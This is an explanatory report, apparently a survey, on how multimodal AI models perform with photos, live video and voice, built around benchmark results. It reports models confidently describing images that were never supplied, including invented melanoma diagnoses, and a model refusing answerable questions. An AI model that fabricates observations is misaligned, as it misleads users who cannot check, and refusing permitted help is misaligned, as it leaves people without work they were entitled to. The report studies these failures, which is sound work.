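| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 47.2% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 (Meta) | 44.8% |
| GPT‑5.6 Sol | 28.5% |
| GPT‑6 Astra with the image removed | 2.4% |

GPT‑6 Astra scored almost twice as high as the older GPT‑5.6 Sol, so models are improving fast. But at its highest reasoning level, it was still nearly 40 points behind people. The last row shows that the questions require the picture.

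The researchers kept only 522 of the 3,466 questions their annotators wrote, including those about video. They dropped any question on which reviewers disagreed, which raises the human score. They also dropped questions that a close-up would answer, so the benchmark leaves out much of what people ask about labels and displays. It is a good test of whether an assistant can judge a situation, such as whether a sofa will fit through a door.

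Guo and colleagues also sorted 8,573 failed attempts by cause. In 53 percent, the model had misjudged something visible, such as the size of an object or the direction it faced. In 41 percent, it had failed to infer something the picture implied but did not show, such as what had just happened. Only 5 percent were errors of logic from correct observations. That fits the small gains from reasoning in the counting tests, since longer reasoning does not help a model that has the wrong facts about a picture.

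### Photographs taken by blind people

Most benchmark pictures are sharp and well framed. Blind people's photos are a better sample of everyday use, because the photographer has a real question and cannot check whether the answer is in the frame. The best-known collection is VizWiz, which grew out of a service that sent blind people's photos and questions to sighted helpers. Many of its photos are blurred, and *BLaVe-CoT* (2025) notes that annotators found about 28 percent of the questions difficult to answer.

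For *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026), Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues followed 20 blind and low-vision people for two weeks in late 2024. Participants photographed whatever they wanted to know about, received a one-sentence description from GPT‑4o and could then ask questions. The researchers checked the results of 551 uses.

There were no false details in 91.8 percent of the descriptions. In an earlier diary study that used a pre-2023 style of captioning model, only 32 percent of descriptions matched what a person would say. The answers to follow-up questions were worse. GPT‑4o got 22.2 percent of them wrong, and 34.6 percent of its answers about text or graphics contained something false.

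The model did best at the general description and worst at the detail the person had asked about. Its mistakes included wrong cooking times and addresses, and a dose of 100 milligrams instead of the 200 on the label. Participants still rated the answers as fairly trustworthy on average, which makes sense, since such mistakes are hard to notice for someone who can't see the label.

Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but even GPT‑4o was much better than the tools blind people had before. Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite a test in which two older reading aids read every word correctly in printed material such as magazines, but only 13 percent of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles.

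EgoBlind, a successor to VizWiz, uses video from the point of view of blind people. In one example from *PAVE* (2026), a user asks about the raised paving that guides blind walkers, and several models say to go straight on, although the path turns right. *PAVE* also revises EgoBlind's reference answers, because a correct answer can be too short to be useful. If a shopper asks whether anyone is helping them find things on the shelves, "yes" is accurate, but the shopper also needs to know that the person is on their left.

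### Receipts and plates of food

Models have been good at reading flat, clear documents for some time. By 2024 the leading ones scored at least 90 percent on DocVQA, a standard set of questions about scanned documents. Receipts are harder because the model has to match each item to a price across a gap, often on creased paper. The same generation of models averaged only 47 percent at counting the rows and columns of a grid, so a model could read every word and number on a long receipt and still attach a price to the wrong line. Users can at least check that the prices add up to the total.

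Estimating the calories in a meal is harder, and better vision would only partly help because a photo has no fixed scale. If a model overestimates each dimension of a portion of rice by 20 percent, it overestimates the volume by 73 percent, because 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 is about 1.73. A fork or a hand in the picture gives some idea of size, but even the newest models are weak at judging size. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, errors about size and fit caused 62 percent of the failures on questions about whether something was physically feasible.

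The photo also leaves out some of what determines a meal's calories. A tablespoon of oil adds about 120 kilocalories but can't be seen once it is mixed into a sauce. An assistant asked "how many calories is this?" should therefore give a wide range and ask how the person cooked the food. A reply of "640" is more precise than the photo allows, however well the assistant identifies the food.

### Office tasks with pictures, sound and tools

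Some jobs require a model to read several kinds of material and then act on it. *TOBench* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 100 such tasks, 67 in customer service and 33 in creative work such as making slides and advertisements. The models had 324 software tools, including ones for editing video, searching the web and filling in spreadsheets.

The best model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5‑Plus, completed 41 percent of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro completed 32 percent each, and people completed 94 percent. A task counts as completed only if the result meets every requirement, so a presentation with all the right content still fails if it has one overlapping text box.

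These are professional tasks, so the 41 percent score is weak evidence of whether an assistant can read a recipe. It is also a poor measure of vision, because the most common mistakes were choosing the wrong tool or giving it invalid settings. Trouble with images and sound mostly appeared once a model had got past those. The models also date from early 2026 or before. Difficulty made a large difference, with Qwen3.5‑Plus completing 26 of the 39 easy tasks but only 2 of the 23 hard ones.

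One kind of failure does carry over to household use. Models often edited a picture or slide and then stopped without looking at the result. In one case, the model was supposed to check a presentation's layout but didn't, and it left elements overlapping. Liu and colleagues had given the models tools for turning a finished document into an image, so the model had a way to catch the mistake.

### When the photo does not show the answer

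A photo may not show the answer. It may be blurred, the expiry date may be on the other side of the packet, or the answer may be something no photo could show, such as the oil in a sauce. The model should then say so and ideally explain how to take a better picture.

For everyday use, recognising when a photo doesn't clearly show the answer probably matters more than a few extra points of accuracy on difficult questions. Take 100 questions, of which 28 have no clear answer in the photo, roughly the share in VizWiz. A model that answers 95 percent of the other 72 correctly and makes something up for the 28 gives about 32 wrong answers. Raising its accuracy on the 72 to 99 percent only reduces that to 29. If its accuracy stays at 95 percent but it recognises half of the 28 unanswerable questions and says so, the number of wrong answers falls to 18.

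Hard exam questions do not test whether a model can tell when a question has no answer, because exam writers make sure that every question has one. Many can also be answered without seeing the picture. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) ran four leading models on six well-known visual benchmarks without the pictures. The models kept 70 to 80 percent of their normal scores on average, using clues in the questions and general knowledge. The medical benchmarks were the easiest to answer this way.

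The same researchers tested how often models point out that a picture is missing by asking questions about images in 20 categories without attaching any. On average, GPT‑5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models tested confidently described details of the non-existent image more than 60 percent of the time. With the kind of extra instructions that researchers often use in tests, most models did so 90 to 100 percent of the time.

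Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose several kinds of medical image, including photos of skin, without supplying any images. They asked 200 times for each kind. The invented findings leaned heavily towards disease, and melanoma was among the common ones. An ordinary user whose photo fails to upload could therefore get a frightening diagnosis.

Models can also refuse too readily. In the diary study, GPT‑4o declined to answer 10.8 percent of the time, even though the researchers graded only questions that the photo could answer. Some of these refusals concerned privacy. The model would not read out the names or addresses on some participants' mail, but it read other participants' salary details to them word for word.

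There is less evidence on how often the newest models report that a photo is too blurred or badly framed to answer from. *MoHoBench* (2025) tests a related kind of honesty with questions that a picture cannot answer, but AI models wrote those questions, mostly about ordinary photographs from a standard research collection. A half-legible label is a different problem, because the model can read part of the text and easily guess the rest. An app can check that a file has arrived before it passes on the question, but it has no such simple check for whether the expiry date is in the frame, so it has to rely on the model to detect that.

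## Live help through a camera and microphone

With a photograph, the user chooses when to ask for help. Someone assembling a chair can take a picture partway through and ask whether it looks right. An assistant watching through a live camera could point out a missing screw without being asked, but it has to decide whether and when to speak, and it should stay silent most of the time.

Proactive help is help that an assistant offers on its own initiative because of what it sees or hears. Suppose a cook props a phone above the hob, asks the assistant to warn them if anything is about to burn, and spends 20 minutes making a curry. There may be two moments when a warning would help. The assistant is useless if it misses both, and the cook will soon switch it off if it keeps commenting on the chopping.

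### A decision every second

Live video usually reaches the model as one or two still pictures a second, along with the sound. According to *EgoVoice* (Kim, 2026), the open model MiniCPM‑o 4.5 takes in one picture and one second of sound every second, then produces a marker for either "listen" or "speak". If the marker is "speak", it then generates the words.

The model decides whether to speak 1,200 times while the cook makes the curry. If it wrongly speaks in 1 percent of those decisions, the cook hears 12 pointless remarks. A model that never spoke would be right more than 99 percent of the time but would fail to warn the cook that the onions were burning, so researchers have to measure missed help and unwanted talk separately.

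The pictures also have to be small because larger ones use more tokens. Even a picture of 640 by 480 pixels takes about 390 tokens by the method described for photographs, so one picture a second adds up to more than 23,000 tokens a minute. Small print that is legible in a photo may be blurred on live video, and the assistant can miss a quick stumble that happens between two pictures.

### 555 moments when someone needs help

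*Omni-Life* (Hong, Shang and colleagues, 2026) tested this kind of help with 400 videos of everyday life. Before each video, the model gets a written task, such as watching a toddler, counting chest presses or looking out for a leak. The user needs help at 555 moments across 290 of the videos. In the other 110, the model should stay silent throughout. Some videos come in nearly identical pairs, but in one video of each pair another person has already dealt with the hazard.

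Each moment has a response window, the period in which help would be useful. In a video of a lift, the window for reporting that the door has opened lasts three seconds. One model reported it 2.4 seconds after the window closed, when the user might already have missed the lift. Recall is the share of the 555 moments at which the model gives the right help within the window. The researchers also count unwanted responses, which begin when the model should be silent, per minute of expected silence.

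They tested twelve configurations, eight of them open models and four commercial ones (Gemini 3.8 Live and three versions of Alibaba's Qwen). Four people also took the test. The table shows the people's average score and the results for six of the configurations.

| | Recall | Videos needing help handled completely correctly | Silent videos with no response |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 62.3% | 53.1% | 91.8% |
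| MOSS‑VL | 5.8% | 4.5% | 82.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 3.4% | 3.8% | 93.6% |
| Qwen3.5 Flash | 4.1% | 3.1% | 80.9% |
| Gander | 1.1% | 2.1% | 99.1% |
| AURA | 12.6% | 0% | 0.9% |
| JoyAI | 20.0% | 0% | 0% |

The best configuration, MOSS‑VL, got everything right in 13 of the 290 videos. JoyAI had the highest recall because it spoke almost constantly. Its scores imply that it gave about 12,700 responses (32 per video), of which 111 were right and on time. Gander almost never spoke.

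The people who took the test missed nearly four in ten of the moments, so the test is hard and some of its reference answers are probably debatable. A realistic target is closer to 60 percent than to 100. People still got about twelve times as many videos entirely right as the best model did.

Gemini correctly answered 78 percent of multiple-choice questions about what the assistant should say. But in the live test, it produced nothing in 230 of the 290 videos that needed help, even though the researchers had turned on its setting for speaking proactively. The multiple-choice test was easier because Gemini could choose from a list, and being asked a question was a clue that something might need saying.

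When models did speak, they sometimes made serious mistakes. AURA described a choking child as eating and smiling. MiniCPM‑o recognised that someone had fallen in a bathroom, then advised cleaning up the water and lifting the person immediately. The reference answer was to avoid moving hastily and call for emergency help.

### Why whole videos are harder than single moments

To handle a video without error, a model has to help at every moment that needs it and stay silent the rest of the time. A video with one such moment usually has a quiet stretch before and after it, so the model has three things to get right. With four moments, it has nine. If the model has the same chance of getting each one right, independently of the others, its chance of handling the whole video without error is as follows:

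| Chance of getting each thing right | Video with one moment | Video with four moments |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 22% | 1% |
| 90% | 73% | 39% |
| 95% | 86% | 63% |
| 99% | 97% | 91% |

A model could therefore be right nine times out of ten and still fail most of the longer videos. This helps explain why JoyAI completed no videos despite a recall of 20 percent, since it also had to stay quiet at other times.

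It does not explain the other models' low scores. Of the videos that need help, 193 (two thirds) have only one moment that needs it. MOSS‑VL's 13 successes were all among these easier videos, a success rate of only 7 percent. No configuration completed any of the 97 videos with several such moments.

For the cook, recall matters more than the whole-video score, as long as the assistant gives few unwanted responses. A warning about the onions is useful even if the assistant later misses the rice. The whole-video score matters when one mistake ruins the whole task, as in sorting a week's tablets, or when people stop paying attention because they trust the assistant to watch. A parent who leaves a toddler alone with a camera would need a score close to 100 percent, over a much longer period than these videos cover.

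### Reminders, later deadlines and spoken tasks

Hong and colleagues also tried to get more help from five of the models by reminding them of the task. When they repeated the full task every five seconds, Gemini's recall rose from 3.4 to 20.5 percent, but its unwanted responses rose from 0.57 to 5.16 per minute of expected silence. At those rates, 20 minutes of expected silence during cooking would bring about 100 unwanted remarks instead of 11.

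Reminders may simply prompt a model to say something. A general reminder every second, without the task details, raised Gemini's recall to 11.7 percent, and repeating the full task every second raised it only slightly more, to 12.4 percent. None of the reminders helped Qwen3.5 Flash.

Slow replies explain only a small part of the low scores. When the researchers extended every response window by ten seconds, the largest gain in recall was about 6 points, from 12.6 to 18.6 percent for AURA. In most of the misses, the help was wrong or never came.

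The scoring seems too strict in one experiment, where the researchers gave the task in speech, as a user probably would, instead of in writing. Qwen3.5 Flash stayed silent through 81 percent of the silent videos when the task was written but through none when it was spoken, largely because it tended to reply within two seconds. In one video, it said that it was watching and asked which basketball rule the user wanted to know about. Few users would mind a quick acknowledgement at the start. MOSS‑VL's silence score also fell, from 83 to 16 percent, but many of its extra responses came later, which would be more annoying.

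### Which users and situations did worst

Average recall across the twelve configurations was 5.6 percent for videos about adults in general, 3.4 percent for people with visual impairments, 1.7 percent for infants and toddlers, 1.5 percent for people with mobility impairments and 0.9 percent for people with chronic conditions. The last two groups have only 11 and 9 moments, so their exact order means little. The result for visual impairment rests on 46 moments and is more worrying, because blind people have some of the strongest reasons to want this kind of help. None of the four commercial configurations gave correct help at any of the 58 moments involving older people.

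Of the five kinds of situation, the assistants did worst in health and caregiving, where they handled an average of 1.2 percent of videos completely correctly. They did best in education and work, at 3.1 percent, although most of those successes came from two videos in which somebody asks the assistant a direct question. Of Gemini's 19 correct responses, 16 were routine, such as answering a question or reporting a count. It gave correct help at only three of the 225 moments when there was a problem to prevent or fix.

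The researchers chose camera positions to suit different devices, but they did not report scores by device because they could not always tell which device had recorded a video. So the results do not show whether models do better with video from glasses than from a phone on a stand.

AI video generators produced 277 of the 400 videos, which let the researchers include falls and other dangers without putting anyone at risk. These events are probably more obvious than those in a real kitchen, though odd movements in generated video could also confuse a model. Of the 555 moments, 300 are in real footage. Gemini would have handled only 6 percent of those even if all its correct responses were in real footage, so the generated videos cannot fully explain its low score.

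### Five commercial services

In *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench*, Feng, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested five services that developers can use to build live assistants. They work for the robot maker AGIBOT and designed the benchmark for robots in places like shops and restaurants, but many of its situations could also happen at home, such as a child climbing a shelf while a nearby adult faces the other way.

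The benchmark has 1,507 sessions. In this part, the researchers played 100 scenes with a risk and 50 ordinary scenes in which the service should have stayed silent. They recorded whether the service spoke without being asked for a response. An AI model also scored the warnings from 0 to 3.

| Service | Spoke when there was a risk | Spoke when it should have been silent | Average score of its warnings |
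|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 | 49% | 66% | 1.63 |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 31% | 50% | 1.39 |
| Doubao | 24% | 22% | 1.88 |
| MOSS Live | 20% | 42% | 1.55 |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 17% | 24% | 1.53 |

Four of the five spoke more often in ordinary scenes than in risky ones, although Gemini's difference could be chance. The problem is worse in everyday use because most scenes are safe. If 5 scenes in 100 involved a risk, then at these rates GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 would speak in two or three of the risky scenes and about 63 of the safe ones. Doubao would speak in one risky scene and about 21 safe ones. With so many false alarms, users would soon learn to ignore either assistant.

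All of these scenes are AI-generated, and the researchers did not test people on them, so it is unclear how many of the risks a person would have noticed. But in real recordings from robots at work, the services also spoke only 18 to 34 percent of the time when a visitor seemed to need help.

The researchers then replayed the scenes and asked aloud at the end whether the assistant should step in. The services nearly always answered, but they averaged only 0.23 to 1.56 on the risky scenes. They averaged 2.16 to 2.74 on the ordinary scenes, where the right answer was that nobody needed help. This pattern would appear if the services usually answered "no", which would mean they were missing many of the dangers and not just hesitating to mention them. Some of the low scores may also reflect vague answers, because the scoring penalised answers without details from the scene.

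### How much depends on the scoring

Kim compared models with human instructors in 170 real recordings of people doing practical tasks, mostly assembly. A model matched an instructor's remark if it started speaking between 2.5 seconds before the instructor and 1.5 seconds after. Gemini Live and two OpenAI models matched about 2 percent of the instructors' remarks. These services wait for the user's voice before responding, and people concentrating on an assembly job say little.

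No model should be expected to reach 100 percent, because even a second instructor would not have spoken at exactly the same moments. But when Kim trained MiniCPM‑o on similar recordings, its recall rose from 11 to 29 percent, which suggests that part of the problem is a lack of training for this task.

Help also has to be short enough to finish before the user acts. On average, the instructors finished speaking 1.7 seconds before the user's next action, while the newer of the two OpenAI models was still talking 16 seconds after the action had begun. At that delay, an instruction to turn a part around would come too late to stop the user from screwing it on backwards.

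*DIVE* (Chen, Liu and Liu, 2026) reports a very different result. It also used recordings of people making mistakes in practical tasks, and GPT‑Realtime‑2.1 responded within the time window every time. This score counts any response, right or wrong, and does not penalize talking at other times. About 65 percent of the responses were correct. When the model had to base its warning on what someone was saying, such as a story that gradually revealed a danger, it responded in time in only 20 percent of cases.

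OpenAI's voice models have scored about 2, 49 and 100 percent on three tests of whether they speak up. The tests used different versions of the model and defined success differently, but the perfect score is surprising for a service that normally waits to be spoken to. The tests with low scores seem a better guide to what users would get without repeatedly prompting the assistant. *Omni-DuplexEval*, another 2026 benchmark, used 660 videos and also found that models struggle to decide when to give reminders.

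All these tests use recordings, so the person in the video cannot respond to what the assistant says. A cook using the assistant live could tell it to be quieter or ask it to check the pan again.

### Phones

Doubao is the clearest example of a product that offers proactive help. ByteDance Seed lists proactive help as one of the three main advances in SeedRealtime, the model in the Doubao phone app. When Feng and colleagues tested the developer version, it spoke in about a quarter of the risky scenes, so the app may not catch every mistake.

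Gemini Live and ChatGPT also accept live video on phones. Gemini Live includes Guided Vision for blind and low-vision users. ChatGPT accepts live video only with its turn-based voice, which mainly suits users who ask questions as they go.

### Glasses

A phone has to be held or propped up, while camera glasses leave both hands free and point the camera roughly where the wearer is looking. They could also help with directions. Voice-only assistants often misjudged which way lost pedestrians were facing, but the glasses' camera could show this.

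Meta's Ray-Ban glasses already combine voice with a camera view from the wearer's position. Google's Intelligent Eyewear, which has Gemini but no display, arrived in November 2026 at prices from $395. Brown (2026), in *I tested Google's $395 Intelligent Eyewear smart glasses*, found them polished in a 30-minute trial but was not sure why anyone would buy them. Brown added that they work with a narrow range of phones and that many people dislike this kind of product. Rutherford (2026), in *The first batch of Android XR smartglasses made me rethink my stance*, was more positive about glasses without a display. Neither review is much evidence about proactive help, because judging it would take many hours of ordinary use.

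Glasses without a display have to say everything aloud, so the wearer cannot ignore an unwanted remark as easily as text on a screen. *AI Smart Glasses for Wearable Intelligence* (2026) recommends that future glasses factor in their level of confidence, how private the situation is and who else is present before speaking. Constant watching also affects bystanders who never agreed to it, because the camera may record them, as Kim warns.

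Wearers can avoid some of these problems by turning the camera on for one job and asking the assistant to check their work after each step. It may still get the answer wrong, but it no longer has to decide when to speak.

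## Abilities that a model has but ordinary use does not show

A latent capability is an ability that a model has but does not show in ordinary use. For example, Claude read the eye chart nearly perfectly only when it had full instructions. Elicitation means getting a model to show such an ability through better instructions, inputs, tools or light training.

A test score depends on both the model and how the tester asked. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers describe AI abilities, argues that a claim about a model's ability means little without a description of how testers elicited that ability. The elicitation gap is the best score anyone reaches without substantial new training, minus the score under ordinary use.

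The size of the gap also depends on how "ordinary use" is defined. If most people give Claude the shorter instructions, the gap on the eye chart is 98.6 minus 50.1, or 48.5 points. If half of them give the full set, the gap is only about 24 points. Abilities that a company holds back are a separate matter, because users cannot bring them out however they ask. For example, OpenAI showed GPT‑4o's image generation in 2024 but did not release it until 2025.

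### Numbered regions in a picture

Someone might photograph the pipes under a sink and ask which valve shuts off the cold tap. The model may recognise the right valve but have trouble indicating where it is. *Set-of-Mark Prompting Unleashes Extraordinary Visual Grounding in GPT-4V* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports a simple way around this for GPT‑4V, the first version of GPT‑4 that could take in pictures.

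One test of GPT‑4V used 177 descriptions of objects in 100 photographs, like "the laptop behind the beer bottle". GPT‑4V was first asked for the coordinates of a box around each object. A box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the total area the two covered, so a box of the right size could be off to one side by up to a third of its width. GPT‑4V got 25.7 percent right.

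They then changed the picture and left the model alone:

1. A separate segmentation model, which finds the outlines of objects, divided the photograph into regions.
2. A program wrote a number on each region, as far as possible from the region's edges and from any smaller region on top of it.
3. GPT‑4V received the numbered picture and the description, and answered with a number.
4. The program looked up that region and drew a box around it.

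This time GPT‑4V got 86.4 percent right, so the elicitation gap was 60.7 points. With 177 descriptions, each score has a margin of error of five or six points, far too small to explain the difference.

The result shows that GPT‑4V could match a description to an object, but not that it could draw accurate boxes itself, because the segmentation model drew the outlines. Two open models of the time, LLaVA‑1.5 and MiniGPT‑v2, could hardly use the numbers at all, which suggests that this matching was a real ability of GPT‑4V and not something any model would show with the same help.

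Small open models can now do this task without the numbers. On the same benchmark, RefCOCOg, a 4-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 scores 88.4 percent and a 27-billion-parameter version scores 90.6 percent, according to *ReferFlow* (2026). The comparison is rough because Yang and colleagues used only a small sample of the benchmark. The larger Qwen model scores 42.2 percent on GroundingME, a harder test of the same kind. GPT‑5 averaged 26.1 percent on another hard test, in *RefBench-PRO* (2025).

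The trick still helps some commercial models too. *GPTNT* (2026) tests models on a bomb-defusing video game, where they have to indicate the right control on a screenshot.

| Model and task | Giving coordinates | Choosing a mark | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT‑4V, described objects (2023) | 25.7% | 86.4% | 60.7 points |
| GPT, game controls (2026) | 4.5% | 80.4% | 75.9 points |
| Gemini, game controls (2026) | 68.6% | 83.9% | 15.3 points |

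Gemini had nearly closed the gap by itself, but GPT had not. *GPTNT* attributes GPT's result to weak spatial ability. However, a score as low as 4.5 percent could also mean that GPT measured the picture on a different scale from the test, and a line of code might fix that mismatch.

Someone with a photo of pipes can get the same benefit by numbering the valves in the photo with the phone's drawing tool and asking which one to turn. Researchers are also training models to add such marks themselves. The model in *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) produces points, lines or paths before it answers.

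### Visual information that does not reach the answer

A model can also get a picture wrong even when part of the model holds the right information. *Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) tested this by comparing vision encoders with complete models built on them.

In one task, the first picture has a marked point, and the second shows the same scene from another angle or in different light, with points labelled A to D. The question is which labelled point matches the marked one. To test the encoder alone, the researchers chose the labelled point whose vector was most similar to that of the marked point. They then asked the complete model the question in words, once with the pictures and once with a blank picture instead. These are some of the results for the encoder DINOv2.

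| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Complete model, blank picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match a point between two views of a scene | 82% | 17% | 25% |
| Judge which of two objects is nearer | 89% | 65% | 60% |
| Match a part between two similar animals or vehicles | 54% | 23% | 30% |
| Find the odd object out | 60% | 32% | 31% |

The encoder had the same weights in both tests, so the complete model received all the information used in the simple comparison, yet it did worse than guessing on the first task. The two tests are less directly comparable for distance, because reading the encoder's output required training an extra component.

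Fu and colleagues used 1,000 examples to find the best additions to the prompt, but accuracy rose only slightly. Training a small part of the language model on 5,000 examples helped much more than training the same number of parameters in the encoder. Measured by prompting alone, these models would therefore have a small elicitation gap, even though the information was there. It seems more accurate to say that they contained information they could not use than that they had a hidden ability to match points. *DepthLM* raises the same question of definition, because it brought out very accurate distance estimates by training models on sparse examples, not just by changing the prompt.

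The encoders that Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues examined also did better than the complete models. On two of the drawing tasks, a simple readout gave the right answer at least 99.47 percent of the time. But sometimes the language model is the stronger part. In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) weakened the visual information in three models and found that the language model could largely make up for it.

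Recent work finds the same problem in newer open models and some ways to reduce it. *The Count Is There, but Misaligned* (2026) extracts the correct number of objects from the internals of models that give a wrong one, and asks the model again when there are signs of a likely error. This improved counting by up to 15.6 percent, though only with artificial pictures and models of up to 8 billion parameters. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) raised accuracy in four families of models by highlighting the parts of the picture that the model's later layers had already picked out. Both methods need access to the model's internals, which users of ChatGPT or Gemini do not have. Anyone can shrink the picture, as *SemVink* (2025) did. Shrinking usually loses detail, but it helped models find images hidden in optical illusions.

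#### Will it fit through the gap?

Commercial models from 2026 still have trouble working out from a picture how objects are laid out in space. One scene in *CueClash* (Dan, 2026) shows a pink cube near the camera and a gap between two objects farther back. The cube is 132 pixels wide in the image and the gap is 60, but the cube looks wider only because it is closer. It would easily fit in the gap, yet Claude Opus 5.5, GPT‑5.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash all answered that it would not.

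Across 600 true-or-false statements about such scenes, the three models scored 79 to 86 percent from the picture. When Dan gave them the objects' positions as numbers, with an exact definition of each relation, they scored 99 to 100 percent. This shows that the models can reason about the layout once they have it. The difference is not an elicitation gap in their vision, because the numbers gave them what they had failed to work out from the picture.

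More reasoning brought out some of the missing ability. When appearances were misleading, GPT‑5.5 correctly judged whether an object would fit 33 percent of the time at low reasoning effort and 57 percent at high effort. Random guessing would score 50 percent. Longer reasoning is therefore worth using for questions such as whether a sofa will fit through a door, but measuring would be much more reliable.

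Outside tools can help more. *Don't Show Pixels, Show Cues* (Janjua, Silva and colleagues, 2026) used a separate program to estimate distances in pictures. GPT‑5 Mini made poor use of the program's output as an image, so the researchers converted it to text listing the nearest and farthest readings in each square of a grid. The model's accuracy at judging which points were closer rose from 52 percent without the program to 81 percent with the text. As with the numbered regions, much of the improvement comes from the other program.

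### Tone of voice

"You've turned the gas off" can be a statement or a worried question, depending on intonation. A speech-to-speech model receives that intonation, but its answer may not reflect it.

Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, tested four open models that take in speech and reply in text. They used recordings in which people said the same or nearly the same words in different tones, and gave the models a transcript, a transcript with a written note about the tone, or the recording. For example, a model that recognised 20 percent of the questions from the transcript, 80 percent with the note and 40 percent from the recording would have gained a third as much from the recording as from the note.

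For questions and statements, three of the models got 30 to 36 percent of that benefit. The fourth, DeSTA2.5‑Audio, got none and answered "statement" every time unless the note indicated otherwise, even though its internal values separated the questions from the statements perfectly. In seven of the 11 combinations of model and recordings that could be tested fairly, the tone could be read from the model's internal values but only partly affected the answer. Microsoft's Phi‑4 Multimodal had a different problem with emotion. Its audio encoder lost most of the information before the language model received it.

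Peng and Nuchged then changed the internal values directly. In one test, this raised the share of angry recordings that a Qwen model labelled as angry from 37 to 100 percent. However, a model that labelled every recording as angry would also score 100 percent, and a strong enough change made the Qwen model label some recordings of other tones as angry too. The edit therefore partly just made the model more inclined to answer "angry".

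The written note suggests that putting the feeling into words is an easier remedy. If a tenant says "I'm worried about this," the model does not need to use the tremor in their voice. Peng and Nuchged did not test models that also produce speech, so their results do not show how often ChatGPT's current voice has the same problem.

### Video generators that solve mazes

Google's Veo 3 makes eight-second videos from a starting picture and a written description. Most people would use it to make clips, but Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could solve mazes. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, they gave it a picture of a maze and asked for a video in which a red circle slides along the path to a green one. The maze counted as solved if the circle arrived without crossing a wall. "Zero-shot" in the title means that Veo had no special training or worked examples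 for the task.

Researchers at Google DeepMind used Veo 3 to generate 18,384 videos for 62 informal tasks and seven measured ones. The model could outline objects, remove backgrounds, show which things float and demonstrate how to roll a burrito. It failed to show how to fold laundry or to plan how to move a sofa through a small door. On puzzles that required rotating or reflecting a shape, it did worse than chance.

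Veo 3 solved 78 percent of the small mazes, counting a maze as solved if any of ten videos succeeded. The single-attempt rate could be anywhere from 14 to 78 percent. It would be 14 percent if every maze were equally hard, and 78 percent if Veo solved some mazes every time and the rest never. Ten attempts are useful for a maze because anyone can check the route. They are much less useful for a demonstration of how to wire a plug, because the person who needs it may not be able to tell which video is safe.

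A language model rewrites each request before it reaches the video model, and Wiedemer and colleagues think the language model probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. In their tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably solve the mazes from the picture alone, so the video model probably solved those itself.

Veo 2, which Google released about half a year earlier, solved 14 percent of the same mazes in ten attempts. Specialised programs still did better than Veo 3 at some tasks. At finding the edges of objects, for example, Veo 3 scored 0.77 in ten attempts, while the best specialised program scored 0.90. Later work extended the approach to medicine. *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?* (2025) cites a study in which video generators could outline organs and other structures in CT scans.

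### Working out where someone took a photo

In April 2025, users of OpenAI's new reasoning model o3 discovered that it could often work out where an ordinary photo was taken. Many people found the widely shared examples unsettling. A model can use clues such as the style of the road markings, the plants, the shape of a roof or part of a shop sign. Deleting the location data that a phone stores with a photo does not prevent this, because these clues are visible in the photo itself.

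The ability surprised users more than researchers. *Image-Based Geolocation Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) had systematically tested general models on it eight months earlier and warned about privacy. Once OpenAI's model was good enough at combining clues, people could use it to work out where a photo was taken without a dedicated feature.

The viral examples are poor evidence of accuracy, because people are more likely to share a correct guess than a wrong one. Proper tests usually report the percentage of guesses that fall within certain distances of the true location. The choice of distance matters because a guess within 25 kilometres only narrows the location to an area larger than Greater London, while a guess within one kilometre narrows it to a neighbourhood.

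The choice of photos also matters, because a model that recognises the Eiffel Tower may not be able to locate a back garden. The 525 photos in *Not Where You Think* (2026) exclude obvious landmarks for this reason, and they include pictures that eight members of the research group took themselves.

Some specialised systems locate a photo by finding similar ones in a large collection with known locations. *Where or Who?* (2026) points out that if the collection includes other pictures by the same photographer, the system may match the photographer's style or camera instead of the place. This raises the scores of specialised systems, which makes general models look like less of a threat to privacy by comparison.

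Newer systems also use tools. *GEO-Detective* (2025) gives a model tools to investigate a picture in several steps, and calls for better privacy defences.

An unreliable model can still threaten someone's privacy. A model that finds the right street for only one photo in fifty would be useless to a lost driver. But if a stalker has 200 photos that someone took near home, and the model's chances are independent from photo to photo, it has a 98 percent chance of getting at least one right. The stalker would still have to work out which guess was correct, though several guesses of the same street would be a strong hint.

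### What counts as evidence

One success shows that a model can do a task, but not that it can do it reliably. Wiedemer and colleagues likewise treat any success rate above zero as a sign of ability and a rate close to one as a sign of reliability. They made 12 videos for each informal task. If one of the 12 works, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 38 percent. If none works, the rate could still be as high as about 20 percent, so 12 failures don't prove that the model lacks the ability.

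Trying many prompts and reporting the best one exaggerates the gap. Suppose a researcher tries 20 prompts on 100 questions, and each prompt has a 50 percent chance of getting any question right. The best prompt will score about 59 percent on average by luck alone, or about 67 percent if there are only 30 questions. In practice, prompts tend to succeed and fail on the same questions, which reduces the effect but does not eliminate it.

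The remedy is to choose the prompt on one set of questions and report its score on another, called a held-out set. A prompt that scored well only by luck will fall back to 50 percent on the second set. Repeating the test also shows how much of a difference is due to chance. Dan did both checks, generating a second set of scenes and repeating the main test three times. The models still tended to follow misleading appearances in the new scenes, and this tendency changed by only about a point between runs.

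Yang and colleagues found that drawing boxes as well as numbers raised the score on one benchmark from 84.4 to 89.2 percent, and they reported the higher score as their main result. That might overstate the benefit by a few points, but it could not explain a 60-point gap.

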